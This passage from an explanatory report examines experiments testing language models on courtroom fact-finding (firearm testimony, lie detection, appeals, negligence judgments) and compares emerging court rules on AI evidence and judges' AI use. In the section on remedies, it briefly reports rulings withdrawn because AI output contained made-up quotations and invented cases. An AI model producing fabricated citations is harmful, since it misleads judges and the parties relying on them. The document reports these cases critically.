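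Pompedda and colleagues also asked GPT-4o 90 true-or-false questions about the scientific report. It got 55.6% right without the report, no better than chance, and 93.3% right with it. The model had either never learned the material or couldn't apply it without help. This is good evidence that supplied knowledge can improve how a model weighs expert testimony, because a careful juror would want to consider known error rates. Unlike the legal fine-tuning discussed earlier, the report bore directly on whether this kind of evidence is reliable.

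The experiment measured the models' caution but not their accuracy, because the case was invented, so there is no true answer to whether the defendant fired the gun. The instructions described the model as "an expert juror" whose expertise came from the report, which encouraged it to agree and may have exaggerated the report's effect. The researchers also didn't test a flawed report or an unfair cross-examination. A skilled lawyer can make a sound expert look foolish, and a model that abandons almost every guilty verdict after a good cross-examination might do the same after a misleading one. In the earlier retrieval experiments, models given altered news articles often adopted the false details.

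### Telling lies from truths

The firearms examiner was at worst overconfident, but other witnesses may be lying. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements from five published collections. The collections contained denials of cheating, opinions about friends, hotel reviews, statements from real trials, and full interview transcripts.

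The researchers also built a retrieval system for each of seven theories of how people lie, using academic texts chosen by the theorists where possible. Each model judged every statement with and without these texts, for a total of 39,200 judgments. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the texts and 54.6% without them, about the same as people usually are. Expert knowledge had greatly changed the model's verdicts in the firearm case, but it didn't improve accuracy here, probably because the theories give weak guidance when a reader has only the words. Some concern facial expressions or nervous behaviour, which a transcript doesn't show.

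The theories did change how often the models judged statements true. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that someone could check. Under it, the models judged only 32.2% of the statements true. They judged 88.1% true under Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe each other and are usually right to. Accuracy hardly differed between theories. If half of the statements were lies and accuracy was about 54.5% in both cases, the results on truths and lies would have been roughly as follows.

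| Theory | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 37% | 72% |
| Truth-default theory | 93% | 16% |

In an investigation, the first model would flag most people as possible liars, and the second would accept nearly everyone's account. Neither is much better than the other at telling liars from honest people.

The type of material can produce the same shift. In an earlier study by Markowitz and Levine, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned towards "true" for opinions about friends and towards "lie" for videos of people being questioned about cheating. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. If used in court, such a model might judge more witnesses to be lying simply because they were being questioned.

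### How a habit of answering "lie" can look like skill

A program that answers "lie" to nine in ten statements, chosen at random, cannot detect lies, but its score still depends on how many of the statements are lies.

| 100 statements | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 lies, 20 truths | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% |
| 50 lies, 50 truths | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |
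| 20 lies, 80 truths | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 26% |

A company could accurately advertise that this program catches 90% of lies without mentioning that it also accuses 90% of honest people of lying. A lie-detection score therefore means little without separate figures for truths and lies.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of attempts to detect lies in text by computer. When 90% of the statements in a collection were of one kind, truthful or deceptive, the programs were right 83.6% of the time on average, less than the 90% they would have achieved by always giving the more common answer.

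On balanced collections, average accuracy was 74.4%. Large language models did no better than much older statistical methods. Trained people who score statements by hand with structured checklists reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75% that more advanced software won't raise without better research methods.

That average is well above the 54.5% in Markowitz and Levine's test, probably because most of the programs had learned from labelled truths and lies of the kind they were then tested on. A program trained on fake hotel reviews can learn how they usually sound. Only about a quarter of the programs in the review were tested on a separate collection, and they tended to do worse there. A court can't get labelled lies by the witness who is about to testify, so 54.5% is probably the better guide to what a chatbot would achieve.

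Even 74.4% accuracy would be of limited use. Suppose 200 of 1,000 witnesses are lying, and a program correctly classifies 74.4% of each group. It would flag 149 liars and 205 honest people, so most of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. At 54.5% accuracy, it would flag 109 liars and 364 honest people. A flagged witness would then have a 23% chance of being a liar, hardly more than the 20% chance for a witness picked at random.

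Models appeared to do much better in a 2025 study by Miah and others, cited by Markowitz and Levine. The models reached nearly 80% accuracy on statements from real trials, but were only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. They did better when they first saw labelled examples. However, Loconte and colleagues note that researchers who use trial transcripts may use the judge's decision to infer which statements were lies. If so, a high score shows that a model agrees with the court about whom to believe, and the court may have been wrong.

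Lie detection also doesn't catch honest mistakes. The neighbour who confused the burglary defendant with his cousin believes what she says, so even a perfect lie detector would classify her testimony as truthful.

### Models in the judge's seat

Two experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran compared models with federal judges. In the first, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), they gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier put to 31 US judges. A military commander had been convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was specifically directed at the crimes.

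In the experiment, the precedent supplied with the case favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

GPT-4o generally followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in the same experiment. The judges were generally influenced by the defendant's character and not by the precedent. When the precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o was less consistent and upheld the conviction more often than the students did.

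This was a test of law, because the model received a statement of facts that both sides had agreed on. It also did not work from the whole file. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words long, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so Posner and Saran first had the model summarise it and the precedent. That was reasonable for a single legal question, but in a dispute about facts, a summary might leave out the one remark by a witness that contradicts the rest of the evidence.

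In the second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A passenger was seriously injured while a friend was driving, and the court set her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

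In half of the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. For the study, that counted as the state where both people lived. The accident always happened in a different state from the one they lived in, so the two approaches gave opposite answers.

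In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the answer that the designers considered correct. The judges did so in 52% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 90%, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota approach rather than the Wyoming one.

The judges' low score exaggerates their errors. They had only 50 minutes, and Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law allows just one answer. The judges also applied the limit on damages less often than the law seemed to require, perhaps because some thought it unjust to limit the damages of a badly injured woman. The scores can't show whether a good judge should resist that feeling, because that depends on the purpose of judging.

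Here too, somebody else had found the facts. Before stepping down because of ill health, a fictional judge had made formal findings on where the accident happened, where the two people lived and how badly the passenger was hurt. Posner and Saran suspect that some of the human judges misread where she had lived at the time. GPT-5 evidently made no such mistake, which suggests it reads case files accurately. But reading a finding accurately is much easier than making one when the passenger says she lived in Nebraska and her landlord says she had moved to Kansas.

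Models can also give different answers when the facts stay the same. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win each of a series of invented legal disputes. Some of the models were inconsistent in up to half of the disputes, even with the randomness setting at zero. Those models are now old, and GPT-5's 200 identical results suggest that newer ones are more consistent when the law is clear.

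### What ordinary people consider reasonable

After finding what happened, a jury in a negligence case may have to decide whether the defendant behaved reasonably. That depends partly on what people expect of each other, so it isn't a plain question of fact. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models share those expectations by repeating, with models, three published experiments first run on lay people. The tests produced nearly 10,000 simulated judgments.

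Each judgment came from a fresh session, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. In the main version, the model also played an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner of average intelligence who leaned towards the Democrats.

The negligence experiment described accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. It varied whether 90% or 10% of people took that precaution and whether it was cheap or expensive. Participants' answers gave a negligence score on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much the score rose with each change.

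| Change in the story | Human participants | Seven models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The precaution is common instead of rare | 5.0 points | 9.7 points |
| The precaution is cheap instead of expensive | 1.1 points | 4.4 points |

People gave more weight to common practice than to cost, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the two in the same order. But common practice affected the models' answers about twice as much as people's, and cost affected them four times as much. The effect of cost on people's answers was so small that it may have been due to chance.

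A similar pattern appeared in the experiment on consent, in which a shop clerk lies to a customer. People thought the customer had consented more fully when the lie was about reward points than when it was about what the product was, even though they thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer. The models reproduced this result but rated consent lower in both cases. On a seven-point scale, people rated consent at 4.7 for the lie about points and 3.7 for the lie about the product, while the models gave 2.4 and 2.1.

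Arbel proposes that judges consult models about lay opinion as they would a dictionary, without being bound by the answers. In *Ross*, Judge Deahl asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a hot car was harmful. Arbel's method would instead ask many simulated people what they thought of the owner's conduct. The answers might show a judge that their own view of reasonable behaviour is unusual. The method is less suitable for close cases, because a model that doubles the importance of common practice could make a borderline defendant look clearly negligent. The models may also have been trained on the published results of the original experiments, although separate sessions make it harder for them to reproduce those results from memory.

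None of this would help establish what the defendant did. The stories state as fact how many people take the precaution and what it costs, but the parties in a real trial might dispute both.

### Whether the evidence is genuine

A model that weighs a case file perfectly can still be wrong if the photographs in it are forged. A team of Canadian researchers is building a free tool to help courts recognise evidence created or altered with AI. The tool uses several detection algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Project co-director Maura Grossman has tried it in two real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful, according to The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026).

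Two attempts are too few to show how often the tool would fail, and the project still has about a year to run. An inconclusive vote is better than a confident mistake. But what caused the difficulty is common to most digital evidence. Social media sites compress images and often remove the metadata, the hidden record of when and how someone made a file. Forwarding a file by email changes it again. By the time of a trial, perhaps three years later, the original may no longer exist.

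Grossman told The Canadian Press that a person would still have to testify about why they thought an item was real or fake. The other side could then question that person, which it could not do with a vote by algorithms. A genuine photograph can also mislead, since a real picture of Cinnamon's car in the shade would not prove that the car was there an hour earlier.

### Cases with a known answer

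To measure how well a model finds facts, researchers need to know what really happened. The experiments used very different standards of correctness.

| Experiment | What the model decided | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm testimony | Guilt, based mainly on one expert | Nothing, because the case was invented |
| Lie detection | Whether a person was lying | Recordings, instructions to participants, or other people's judgments |
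| *Judge AI* | An appeal on agreed facts | The precedent supplied |
| *Silicon Formalism* | Which state's law applied | The designers' reading of the law |
| Reasonable conduct | Negligence, consent and contract terms | The answers of human participants |

None of these studies gave a model several witnesses who disagreed about the same event and then compared its finding with the truth. The firearm case had a single witness and no closing arguments. Most lie-detection tests use isolated statements, and fake reviews are the most common material.

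Real case files contain the conflicting testimony that these experiments lack, but usually the only answer to check a model against is the court's finding, which may be wrong. A published judgment may also have been in the model's training data.

Some lie-detection researchers ask participants to describe an object or a video, or to take part in a mock crime, so that they can check each statement against what happened. Loconte and colleagues found that only 36 of the 289 reports used evidence of this quality. In another 110, the researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check what each person said. Accuracy in such studies was about six percentage points higher, after adjustment for other differences, so labelling statements as true or false without checking them can make a program look more accurate than it is.

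The same method could work for whole cases. Researchers could stage a theft in front of hidden cameras, with some witnesses who saw it badly and a thief who denies it. Lawyers could question them all, and models and human jurors could decide the case from the same transcripts. Researchers could then check the verdicts against the recording to see who was right, and whether cross-examination had made the models and jurors more accurate or only more doubtful.

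Such a test would still be easier than a trial in some ways. A volunteer who pretends to have stolen a wallet has little to lose, while a real defendant may face years in prison and may have had months to prepare a story.

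## What do court rules now allow?

The US federal courts have no evidence rule written for AI output, and a draft of one, Rule 707, has stalled. Rules on judges' own use of AI vary widely. Quebec's courts bar judges from using generative AI to analyse facts, while Brazil's judicial authorities allow supervised use of systems that help weigh evidence. A party can object when its opponent offers a chatbot's answer as evidence, but may never learn that the judge consulted a chatbot.

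### The gap in the evidence rules

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert witnesses. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert relied on AI, the judge applies the same test to that reliance.

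A party can avoid the test by calling no expert. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, and his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". That witness can confirm that the program produced the match, but can't explain how it compares faces or how often it is wrong.

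The party must still authenticate the match by showing that it is what the party says it is. The standard is low, because the judge asks only whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find the item authentic. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party meet this same low standard by showing that a process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that the committee did not intend courts to judge AI evidence under that rule.

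According to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. A judge would probably still have discretion to exclude that testimony as more misleading than useful.

### What Rule 707 would require

The first sentence of the committee's original two-sentence proposal covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who testified to the same thing. A judge could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702 (a)-(d)", as Law360 quoted the text. The second sentence exempted basic scientific instruments. The law firm Proskauer's article *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report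 concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

In May 2026 the committee preferred a longer draft, which Furman's report prints in full. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and makes several other changes:

- The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
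- The party must give its opponent reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to respond.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a court may judicially notice under Rule 201.

According to the committee's explanatory note, a judge would usually consider whether the training data was representative of the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, although validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that problem.

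A chatbot's answer would not easily meet these conditions. Companies regularly replace their models, so repeating a question months later may not reproduce the answer. In the Dutch contract dispute between UMS and AIH, the lawyer hadn't even supplied the prompt. A chatbot's verdict on a whole case would be harder still to validate, because researchers have not tested models on cases where witnesses conflict and the truth is known. A narrow tool that reads one kind of medical scan could meet the conditions much more easily, since researchers can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses.

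Draft Rule 707 may not cover many everyday facts, because it applies only where a human would have to qualify as an expert to give the same evidence. A witness would need veterinary expertise to say how quickly a dog develops heatstroke, but not to say that a car in a photograph is in the shade. If a party offered a chatbot's description of that photograph, the rule might not apply, and the judge would have to rely on the existing rules.

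The exception for judicial notice is also unclear. The draft rule exempts "facts that may be judicially noticed", which could include the general fact that cars heat up in the sun. The committee's note describes a narrower exception, for cases where the court can take judicial notice that the AI process itself is reliable. This difference may rarely affect a result, because if a fact is beyond reasonable dispute, a party can ask the court to notice it without mentioning a chatbot.

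### The arguments over the rule

Supporters of proposed Rule 707 argue that a party should not escape the reliability test by presenting AI output without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

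Some opponents saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait until the technology had developed further. Waiting has an advantage, because rules take years to change and a definition of AI written now may become outdated. But a better rule several years later would do little for people whose cases come up in the meantime, such as a defendant convicted partly on an unreliable match.

Other critics feared that the rule would have the opposite of its intended effect. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, supported the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries, but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony". Lawyers might read a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as an invitation to offer it that way.

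The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth disputed this, saying "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right about the original text, which added a condition without removing any. The redraft also addresses much of the objection by normally requiring an expert. Some commentators wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

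Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers a computer printout. The redraft uses a definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. This definition excludes a plain printout but arguably still includes a simple forecasting program that most people wouldn't call AI.

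Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for a January 2026 hearing argued against borrowing the expert test, on the grounds that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee kept the expert test. With separate standards, the same output could face one test when an expert presented it and a different one when no expert did.

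Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that the statement is true. There are many exceptions, but a witness generally can't testify that a neighbour said the defendant did it, because the neighbour isn't there to answer questions. Bellin proposes extending the definition to include statements by AI, so that the officer could not simply repeat what ChatGPT concluded.

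The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because the rule's solution is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is a fair objection to cross-examination as a remedy, but it also supports Bellin's reason for exclusion. Bellin's proposal usefully covers everyday statements that need no expertise. Its weakness is that several hearsay exceptions, such as the one for statements made in the excitement of an event, depend on human psychology, so judges would have to decide which ones make sense for a chatbot.

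A judge who admitted AI output under Rule 707 would still have to deal with the lack of cross-examination. The committee's note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. An opponent could also show that the system had given inconsistent answers, much as the judges in *Ross* did by rewording their questions to ChatGPT.

### From publication to delay

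After a meeting on 2 May 2025, the advisory committee recommended publishing the proposal (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2025). The vote was eight to one, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, approved publication on 10 June, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The advisory committee received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

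On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee discussed the comments and the redraft. It agreed that the changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment but decided not to start one yet. Furman explains that the committee wanted experts in technology and law to examine the draft at its autumn meeting and help it decide whether any rule was necessary.

The Standing Committee approved other evidence proposals for publication at its meeting on 3 and 4 June, but the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) mentions Rule 707 only as a matter under "continued consideration". The only evidence rules the judiciary put out for comment on 14 August were 104 and 902, according to the Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

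The proposed change to Rule 104 would still matter for everyday facts, because it would expressly let judges consider "common knowledge and experience" when deciding whether evidence is relevant. The change concerns only whether evidence is admitted, so it would not let common knowledge fill a gap in the proof, which was the dispute in *Ross*.

The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* that the committee would use that month's symposium to ask first whether the AI rules were needed, and then how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*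 reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, and attributes the trouble to the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

Any rule that the advisory committee approves must still pass the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and then go to Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 would not take effect for more than three years. Bellin's abstract says the proposal did not survive public comment, which is true of the original text, but the committee kept working on a replacement.

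The committee treated deepfakes, meaning fabricated recordings or images made with AI, as a separate problem. Under its draft Rule 901(c), a party who called a video fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. The party offering the video would then have to prove it more likely than not authentic. The first requirement would prevent a party from delaying a trial by calling a video fake without evidence. The committee wants to keep the draft ready in case courts need it.

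IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge, though that count can't include forgeries that nobody noticed. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has already drafted rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

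### When the judge uses the model

Rule 707 would not govern a judge who privately asks a chatbot about the evidence, because nobody has offered the answer as evidence. Courts mostly deal with such use through guidance on judicial conduct.

The clearest rule is in the guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted jointly in 2026, which bar judges from using generative AI to analyse facts or to assess evidence or credibility. A Quebec judge therefore could not ask a model which of two witnesses to believe. Asking whether a particular piece of damaged insulation was still usable, as the Dutch judge did, would probably break the rule too. It is less clear whether a judge could ask about the average lifespan of solar panels, which is a general fact but may help decide the dispute.

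The 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales describes AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and for administrative work, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue and must read the underlying documents themselves. They generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so the parties may not learn that a judge used AI.

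In July 2025, the US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI. The guidance tells them to check the output and cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Deciding which of two witnesses to believe is surely a core function. Preparing a table of what each witness said is less clearly one, but a model that leaves out an important remark could still influence the finding.

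The interim guidance leaves individual courts to develop their own policies. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, said the federal courts were "operating on an ad hoc basis", according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey of federal judges, found that one in three permit AI use in their chambers and one in four have no official policy. Most of the judges surveyed had not been offered any AI training. Those who used AI used it mainly for legal research and document review.

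Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up. Other judges were exploring the use of AI to draft jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings. Using AI to suggest a question is easier to defend than using it to suggest a finding, because the witness answers the question in front of both sides.

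Brazil permits more. Under Resolution 615 of 2025, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, allows systems that evaluate evidence, including documents, witness testimony and expert reports, but classes them as high-risk. Courts that use these systems must audit and monitor them, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. The permission applies to systems that the courts assess and supervise, and isn't a general licence to ask a public chatbot who is telling the truth.

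### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI systems themselves as well as their use. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. Systems intended for similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk.

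Courts may use a high-risk system, but its developer must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and make it suitably accurate. Courts that use the system have duties too, including assigning competent people to oversee it. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and the high-risk category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

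The classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose. Software sold to courts for comparing witness statements clearly qualifies. It is less clear how the Act would treat a general chatbot that a judge consults about solar panels, since its developer did not design it for courts.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes AI systems used in courts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, European judges must rely mainly on national procedure and their own courts' guidance.

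### What a party can do about a judge's use of AI

A party who thinks a judge left the decision to a chatbot usually can't sue the judge for damages. In 2026 a US court ruled that judicial immunity protected a judge accused of this. Immunity covers judicial acts, even seriously mistaken ones, so that judges can decide cases without fear of lawsuits from the losing side. Because immunity applies whether or not the accusation is true, the ruling doesn't mean that judges may delegate their decisions to AI.

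The main remedy is to challenge the decision. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations, misstated case outcomes and allegations that nobody had made. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on invented cases.

Those errors were visible in the written rulings, because anyone can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. But if a judge asks a chatbot whether a witness sounds truthful and then writes "I found her evidence unconvincing", the parties have nothing comparable to check. They may suspect that the judge used AI but be unable to prove it.

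Findings of fact are also harder to overturn on appeal than rulings on law. In a federal civil case tried without a jury, the appeals court considers questions of law afresh but must accept the judge's factual findings unless they are clearly erroneous. This deference is usually justified by the fact that the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. That reason would not apply if a model had judged their credibility from a transcript, but the party appealing would first have to show that this had happened.

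A party can also ask a judge to reconsider, or file a complaint of judicial misconduct. A complaint may lead to discipline, but it doesn't change the judgment.

### Where the rules differ on facts

| Rule or guidance | Who uses the AI | What it allows on facts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft Rule 707 | A party | Expert-like output, if the party proves it reliable | Not in force |
| Quebec guidelines | A judge | No analysis of facts, evidence or credibility by generative AI | Adopted in 2026 |
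| England and Wales guidance | A judge | Summaries, but the judge must read the evidence | Issued in 2025 |
| US interim guidance | A judge | Assistance, but no delegation of the decision | Issued in 2025 |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | A judge | Supervised systems that help evaluate evidence | Issued in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | A judge or arbitrator | Systems that meet the high-risk requirements | Duties start in December 2027 |

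All the rules for judges leave the final decision with a person, but they differ on how much of the earlier work a model may do. Quebec stops the model before it begins to analyse the facts, whereas Brazil and the EU focus on making the system safe enough to assist. Quebec's approach is easier to state, but a judge working alone could break it unnoticed. Audits and logs leave more of a record, but only if the judge uses the approved system rather than a chatbot on a phone.

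Under draft Rule 707, a party offering AI output would have to notify the other side and prove that the output was reliable. But under the English guidance, a judge could read an AI summary of the same evidence without telling anyone.

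## If a model is usually right, why is its verdict not proof?

Even if a language model judges everyday facts correctly 96% of the time, more often than most people do, a court would have good reasons not to treat its verdict as proof of a disputed fact. Most of the model's correct answers may be about facts that nobody disputes, and it usually has no information about the event beyond what the court has heard. These reasons don't show that judges are more accurate than models, and some would weaken if a model proved more accurate on real disputes.

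### The facts that reach a trial

In an invented example, a model judges 10,000 everyday claims, of which 9,500 are easy and 500 are disputed. It is right on 98% of the easy claims and 60% of the disputed ones, so it judges 9,310 + 300 = 9,610 correctly, an overall accuracy of 96.1%. Someone who knew only that figure would expect about 4 mistakes in every 100 verdicts, but the model makes 40 in every 100 on disputed claims.

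Trials deal mostly with disputed claims, because parties usually admit facts they can't sensibly deny and a judge can take judicial notice of others. A model's accuracy falls as the share of disputed claims rises.

| Share of claims that are disputed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 79.0% |
| 90% | 63.8% |
| 100% | 60.0% |

Most verdicts also depend on several facts. The D.C. Court of Appeals explains that to convict Niya Ross, the prosecution had to prove that she failed to protect her dog from the weather, that she had no justification or excuse, and that she was at least aware of a "plain and strong likelihood" of harm. If a model were right about each of these 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 73% of the time.

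The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a related puzzle, the conjunction paradox. If a plaintiff proves two independent claims with a probability of 0.7 each, each claim meets the civil standard, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49. Scholars disagree about whether the plaintiff should win.

The selection argument has limits. It doesn't show that human judges would beat the model, because they probably do worse on disputed facts too. Researchers could also remove the problem by testing models on disputed facts alone. And even a reliable figure of 60% would seem to satisfy the civil standard of "more likely true than not".

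### From most cars to this car

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 cars parked for eighty minutes in 98°F heat become dangerous for a dog. A model that always answers "dangerous" would be right 95% of the time. Its five mistakes would all be cars that stayed cool enough, perhaps because of shade and open windows. If courts convicted owners on the model's answer, they would convict every owner whose dog was safe.

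A generalisation can therefore be true without settling the circumstance that matters in a particular case. In *Ross*, the majority compared Cinnamon with dogs in three cases from other states where appeal courts had upheld convictions. The dog in New Hampshire had a body temperature of over 105°F (41°C) and needed round-the-clock veterinary care. The dogs in Ohio were panting heavily and had dry, hot tongues. Cinnamon, by contrast, "looked fine" after about forty minutes.

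Judge Deahl pointed out that the dogs in the earlier cases had been in their cars for less time and on cooler days, such as forty minutes at 84°F (29°C) in the Ohio case. The majority thought this made Cinnamon's condition more significant. If dogs became ill in milder conditions and she did not, something was probably different about her car. Once the court considered her condition, the earlier cases no longer suggested that she had been in danger.

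Philosophers call part of this difficulty the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who both smokes and exercises. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer, neither figure is this person's risk. Similarly, Ross's car belonged to the class of cars parked in 98°F heat, and also to the smaller class of those with all four windows partly open. A person who questions a chatbot chooses the class by deciding which details to mention.

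Courts still rely on generalisations when realistic exceptions are rare. The D.C. court had allowed a finding that a fairly new car was worth more than $250 without direct evidence of its value. Deahl also thought that if an owner had broken a dog's legs with a baseball bat, nobody would need further proof that this was likely to harm it. The reference class problem affects witnesses too, because a court can compare the same witness with people who give detailed accounts or with people who seem nervous. The argument therefore doesn't exclude every general answer from a model, but it does require someone to ask what could make this case an exception and whether anyone has checked.

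### Counting the same evidence twice

A model's verdict can seem to confirm a witness when it only repeats what the witness claimed. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows the difference:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

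In the earlier burglary example, a neighbour says she saw the defendant under a street light. The numbers here are invented. Before she testifies, the odds that he was there are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Her identification is four times as likely if he was there as if he wasn't, so it raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

The court then hears from a second source. A phone record that places him nearby doesn't depend on the neighbour's eyesight, so if it also has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 4 to 1. Suppose the second source is instead a model that has read only the neighbour's statement and answers "present". Its likelihood ratio must take her testimony as given:

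Pr("present" | he was there and she testified) ÷ Pr("present" | he was not there and she testified)

Her statement reads the same whether she saw the defendant or his cousin, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

| Evidence | Odds that he was there | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the neighbour testifies | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Neighbour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
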